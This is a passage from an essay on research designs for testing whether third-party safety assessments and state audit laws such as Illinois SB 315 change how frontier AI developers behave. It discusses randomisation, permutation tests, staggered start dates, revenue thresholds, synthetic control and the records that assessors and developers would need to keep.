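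The assessor can get more information from the same nine developers by reporting on all of them in random order, three each year. Each year, the researcher can compare developers that have had a report with those still waiting. There are 1,680 possible orders. Alternatively, the assessor can sort the developers into three groups of similar companies and draw one from each. This prevents the three strongest companies from being drawn together by chance, but it allows only 27 possible draws, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

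Random assignment requires an assessor willing to let chance decide what it assesses, and a list of developers and questions that stays fixed after the draw. The reports should rely on public evidence, because a developer might refuse to cooperate. If one does, the researcher must still count it among the developers drawn, because replacing it with a willing company would bring back the selection problem.

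The main danger is that the published reports also affect the six developers without reports. A sign of this would be that those developers suddenly improve on the subjects the reports covered, but not on other subjects.

### Drawing recommendations within each developer

An assessor can also randomise which of its recommendations to a developer it makes public. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, giving 333 developer-indicator pairs. It gave each company three or four recommendations, but researchers can't treat these as an experiment because they mostly concerned the company's weaknesses, where scores tend to rise even without a recommendation, and because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all received the same three.

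In an experiment, the reviewers would write advice on every indicator where a developer could improve, and the institute would publish a random selection of it. The researcher would compare progress on the indicators with and without public advice. Because both sets belong to the same company, a new chief executive or a jump in revenue that raises all the scores equally would not affect the comparison. The institute would need a score for each indicator, since its reviewers now grade only the six categories. The scorers should not know which advice the institute had published.

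The 333 pairs are not 333 independent observations, because one decision can change several indicators. A developer that rewrites its safety framework, for example, may improve on all four indicators in that category. For a simple average of all the pairs, the number of independent observations they are worth is

333 ÷ (1 + 36 × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the changes in any two indicators at the same developer. If *r* is 0.2, the 333 pairs are worth about 41 independent observations. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth about 18, and if every indicator moves together they are worth nine, one for each developer.

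Comparing indicators within a developer removes changes common to all 37 indicators, but not changes common to a few related ones. Choosing whole categories at random is therefore safer, for example by publishing advice in three of the six categories for each developer. Each developer then has 20 possible draws, and the nine together have about 512 billion. Researchers can't check them all, so they use a random sample of draws. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics with grouped data, gives 99,999 as an example sample size. The permutation test should redraw whole categories, as the assessor did, because treating each indicator as a separate draw would make the result look too certain.

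Even a very small *p*-value would apply only to these nine companies. If OpenAI followed every recommendation and the others followed none, the study would have found only one responsive company, no matter how many indicators improved.

This design fails if developers move effort from one category to another. If scores rise by 4 points in the categories with public advice and fall by 2 in the others, the gap is 6 points, although the average score has risen by only 1. A developer could also respond to the advice by improving every category equally, which would leave no gap. To detect either response, the assessor could give three randomly chosen developers no public advice. Their scores would show how the unadvised categories at the other six would probably have changed without any advice.

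### Audit laws with different start dates

If no assessor will randomise, a researcher can look for a law that requires some developers to have an audit before others. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists three US state laws with different dates. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The California and New York laws do not require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

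The Illinois law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit duty applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

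The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that doesn't have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

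A staggered-start study needs similar developers that begin at different times for reasons unrelated to their conduct. These laws provide few. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that each state's law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which includes practically every major developer in the world. The same companies therefore face all three laws, and those that already qualify in 2028 will start their Illinois audits at the same time.

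The only developers that start audits later will be those that grow large enough for the law to cover them. If a developer with a large enough model first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028, it will qualify in January 2029 and need an audit from about the start of April. It could serve as a comparison for 2028, but a company growing that fast may also be changing its safety work for other reasons.

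Researchers can also compare the same developers before and after 2028. California already requires safety frameworks, so the audit will be the main new duty in Illinois. But developers have had plenty of time to prepare. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill in May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. The White House accord also asks signatories to use independent external auditors, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. If safety spending or disclosure starts rising in 2026 or 2027, a comparison of 2027 with 2028 will miss part of the law's effect.

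*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* recommends a permutation test as a benchmark even when nobody assigned the law at random. If the result would be unconvincing even with random assignment, the data don't provide strong evidence without further assumptions. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes shuffling the dates as well as the companies, which gives many more combinations. But the extra combinations don't add developers to the study, and it is hard to treat 2026 and 2028 as interchangeable when new models and laws appear every few months.

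Other laws could disrupt the comparison. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers, although one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. SB 315 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law if Illinois approves it. If a federal audit duty began in 2028, the study could not separate its effects from those of the state duty.

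Auditors may also differ, since one developer might hire an accounting firm and another a small group of technical specialists. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that SB 315 requires auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that may reduce such differences. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards, and its AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. Because these laws concern auditors' qualifications, they could change the quality of audits partway through a study without changing which developers need an audit.

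### Comparing developers on either side of $500 million

Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below the revenue threshold in SB 315. A developer with revenue of $510 million needs an annual audit and one with $490 million doesn't, although the two may be alike in most other ways. If hundreds of companies were near the threshold, researchers could use regression discontinuity, as the study of ESG labels did.

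Very few developers probably have annual revenue near the $500 million line. To be covered, a company must also have trained a model above the computing threshold, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the law covers only a handful of developers today. Anthropic earns more than $500 million in an average week, so researchers can't learn much from it about a company that earns that in a year. If two developers were just above the line and two just below, there would be six ways to choose the audited pair, so the smallest possible *p*-value would be 1/6, or 0.17.

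The number of developers above the computing threshold may grow. Mondaq cites a forecast that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but several of those will belong to the same companies. The result would also apply only to developers near the threshold. An audit might greatly improve a company with a small safety team but do little for Google.

This design fails if companies arrange to stay below the threshold, for example by delaying a contract until January. A cluster of developers with revenue slightly under $500 million would be a warning sign, but private companies often don't publish their revenue. Illinois will at least publish a list of the large developers that file the disclosure statement it requires from January 2027, so researchers will know which ones filed a year before the audits begin.

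### Building a comparison from several developers

When only one developer is assessed, researchers can try synthetic control. They use a weighted mix of other developers, chosen to match the assessed developer's past scores, to estimate what would have happened without the assessment. For example, Meta scored 1.32 in the July 2026 index, and a mix of 39% Google DeepMind (2.01) and 61% Z.ai (0.88) gives the same score. If only Meta were audited and it then reached 1.60 while the mix reached 1.40, the estimated effect would be 0.20.

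Matching Meta on one score doesn't make a weighted mix of other companies similar to it, since Z.ai operates under Chinese regulation and Google DeepMind belongs to a company with its own cloud business. The method needs a long record of the mix and Meta moving together, but the index has had only four editions, and Alibaba and Mistral missed the early ones. With so few scores and so many possible weights, a good match could easily be a coincidence.

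For some developers, no match is possible. Anthropic scored 2.66 and the next-best company 2.28, so no weighted average of the others can reach Anthropic's score. Mistral, which scored lowest, has the same problem. When the fit is poor, there is a gap between the developer and its weighted average before the assessment. Researchers can subtract a constant gap, but they then have to assume that it would have stayed the same.

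To judge whether an estimated effect is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for every other developer as if it had been assessed. With nine developers, the lowest possible *p*-value is again 1/9, which occurs when the assessed developer has the largest effect. Synthetic control is therefore more useful for describing a case than for proving that an assessment worked.

### Testing the role of other monitors

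The experiment with recommendations can also test whether an assessment has more effect on developers that others already watch closely. The researcher calculates how much more each developer improved in the categories with public advice than in the others, then compares the average for the four closely watched developers with the average for the other five. But the existing scrutiny was not randomly assigned, and most of the less-watched developers are outside the United States, so a difference between the groups could come from their home countries.

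The study would be better if it also randomised some of the scrutiny. In randomly chosen categories, the assessor could brief a regulator or a group of large investors on the developer's weaknesses, whether or not it published its advice. The table gives invented average improvements in score.

| | No briefing | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| No public advice | 1 | 3 |
| Public advice | 4 | 9 |

Public advice adds 3 points without a briefing and 6 with one, so advice and briefings are complements in this example. If the figure for both together had been 5, advice would have added only 2 points with a briefing, and they would be substitutes.

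A regulator that receives a briefing on one subject may start asking about other subjects too, which would make the comparison less clear. Researchers could check for this by recording which subjects the regulator raises with each developer. Six categories for each of nine developers would also leave few observations in each cell of the table, so the study could detect only a large interaction.

### What assessors and developers would have to record

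None of these designs can connect an assessment to a release or a budget unless somebody records the right information at the time.

| Record | Who should make it, and when | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding, with its severity | The assessor, on the day it tells the developer | Whether the finding came before the decision |
| Faults the developer already knows about | The developer, in a sealed log before testing starts | Whether its own staff had found the fault |
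| Planned release date, access and safeguards | The developer, in a sealed file before testing starts | Whether the plan changed |
| Safety spending | The developer, every quarter | Whether the work grew or managers relabelled it |
| The decision, its date and the reasons | The executive who made it, on the same day | Whether the finding played a part |
| Tests that a developer refused or ended early | The assessor, when this happens | Whether bad results are missing |

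A third party could hold the sealed files and open them after the release, so that developers would not have to reveal their plans to rivals. The study needs one definition of safety spending for all developers, and that definition should not change during the study, even if a better one becomes available. It could cover staff hours and computing power for safety research, dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and the monitoring of models in use, with separate totals for each. For people who also do other work, only the hours they spend on safety would count.

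SB 315 will provide a few of these records. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, and a large developer must also describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to publish the release date they originally planned. It is unclear when the reporting duty starts, because the Act gives no separate date for these reports. Morrison Foerster says the law takes effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review lists the reports under January 2028.

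Developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The Act exempts any unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so researchers would need the developers' cooperation to read them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports that includes scope, reasoning and recommendations. That would make reports easier to compare, but researchers would still need the sealed plans to know what a developer changed.

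### Experiments that don't withhold a safety finding

Every developer in a study should receive the findings about its own systems privately and at once, even if this means losing a comparison group. A dangerous fault that the assessor keeps to itself could hurt people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. If the danger is serious and the developer doesn't act, the assessor should alert the authorities.

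Assessors can still randomise publicity, for example by publishing some reports after 30 days and others after 120, or by publishing full reports on some developers and short summaries on others. If developers with early or detailed publicity make more repairs, publicity probably caused the difference. Such a study can't measure the effect of the test itself, because every developer has been tested. Delaying a report can also harm customers who would have used it to protect themselves, so assessors should publish immediately whenever the information could help customers avoid serious harm.

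Assessors could study the effect of the test itself by choosing which models to test by lottery. Their limited capacity already forces them to leave out some models, as METR did with GPT-5.5. When an assessor has time for only three of six models that it considers about equally risky, a lottery is no less fair than its usual choice and doesn't change the total amount of testing. The assessor should test any unusually dangerous model first and leave it out of the lottery. Someone with no stake in the results should have the power to stop the experiment, because researchers who have waited a year for their comparison will be reluctant to cut it short.
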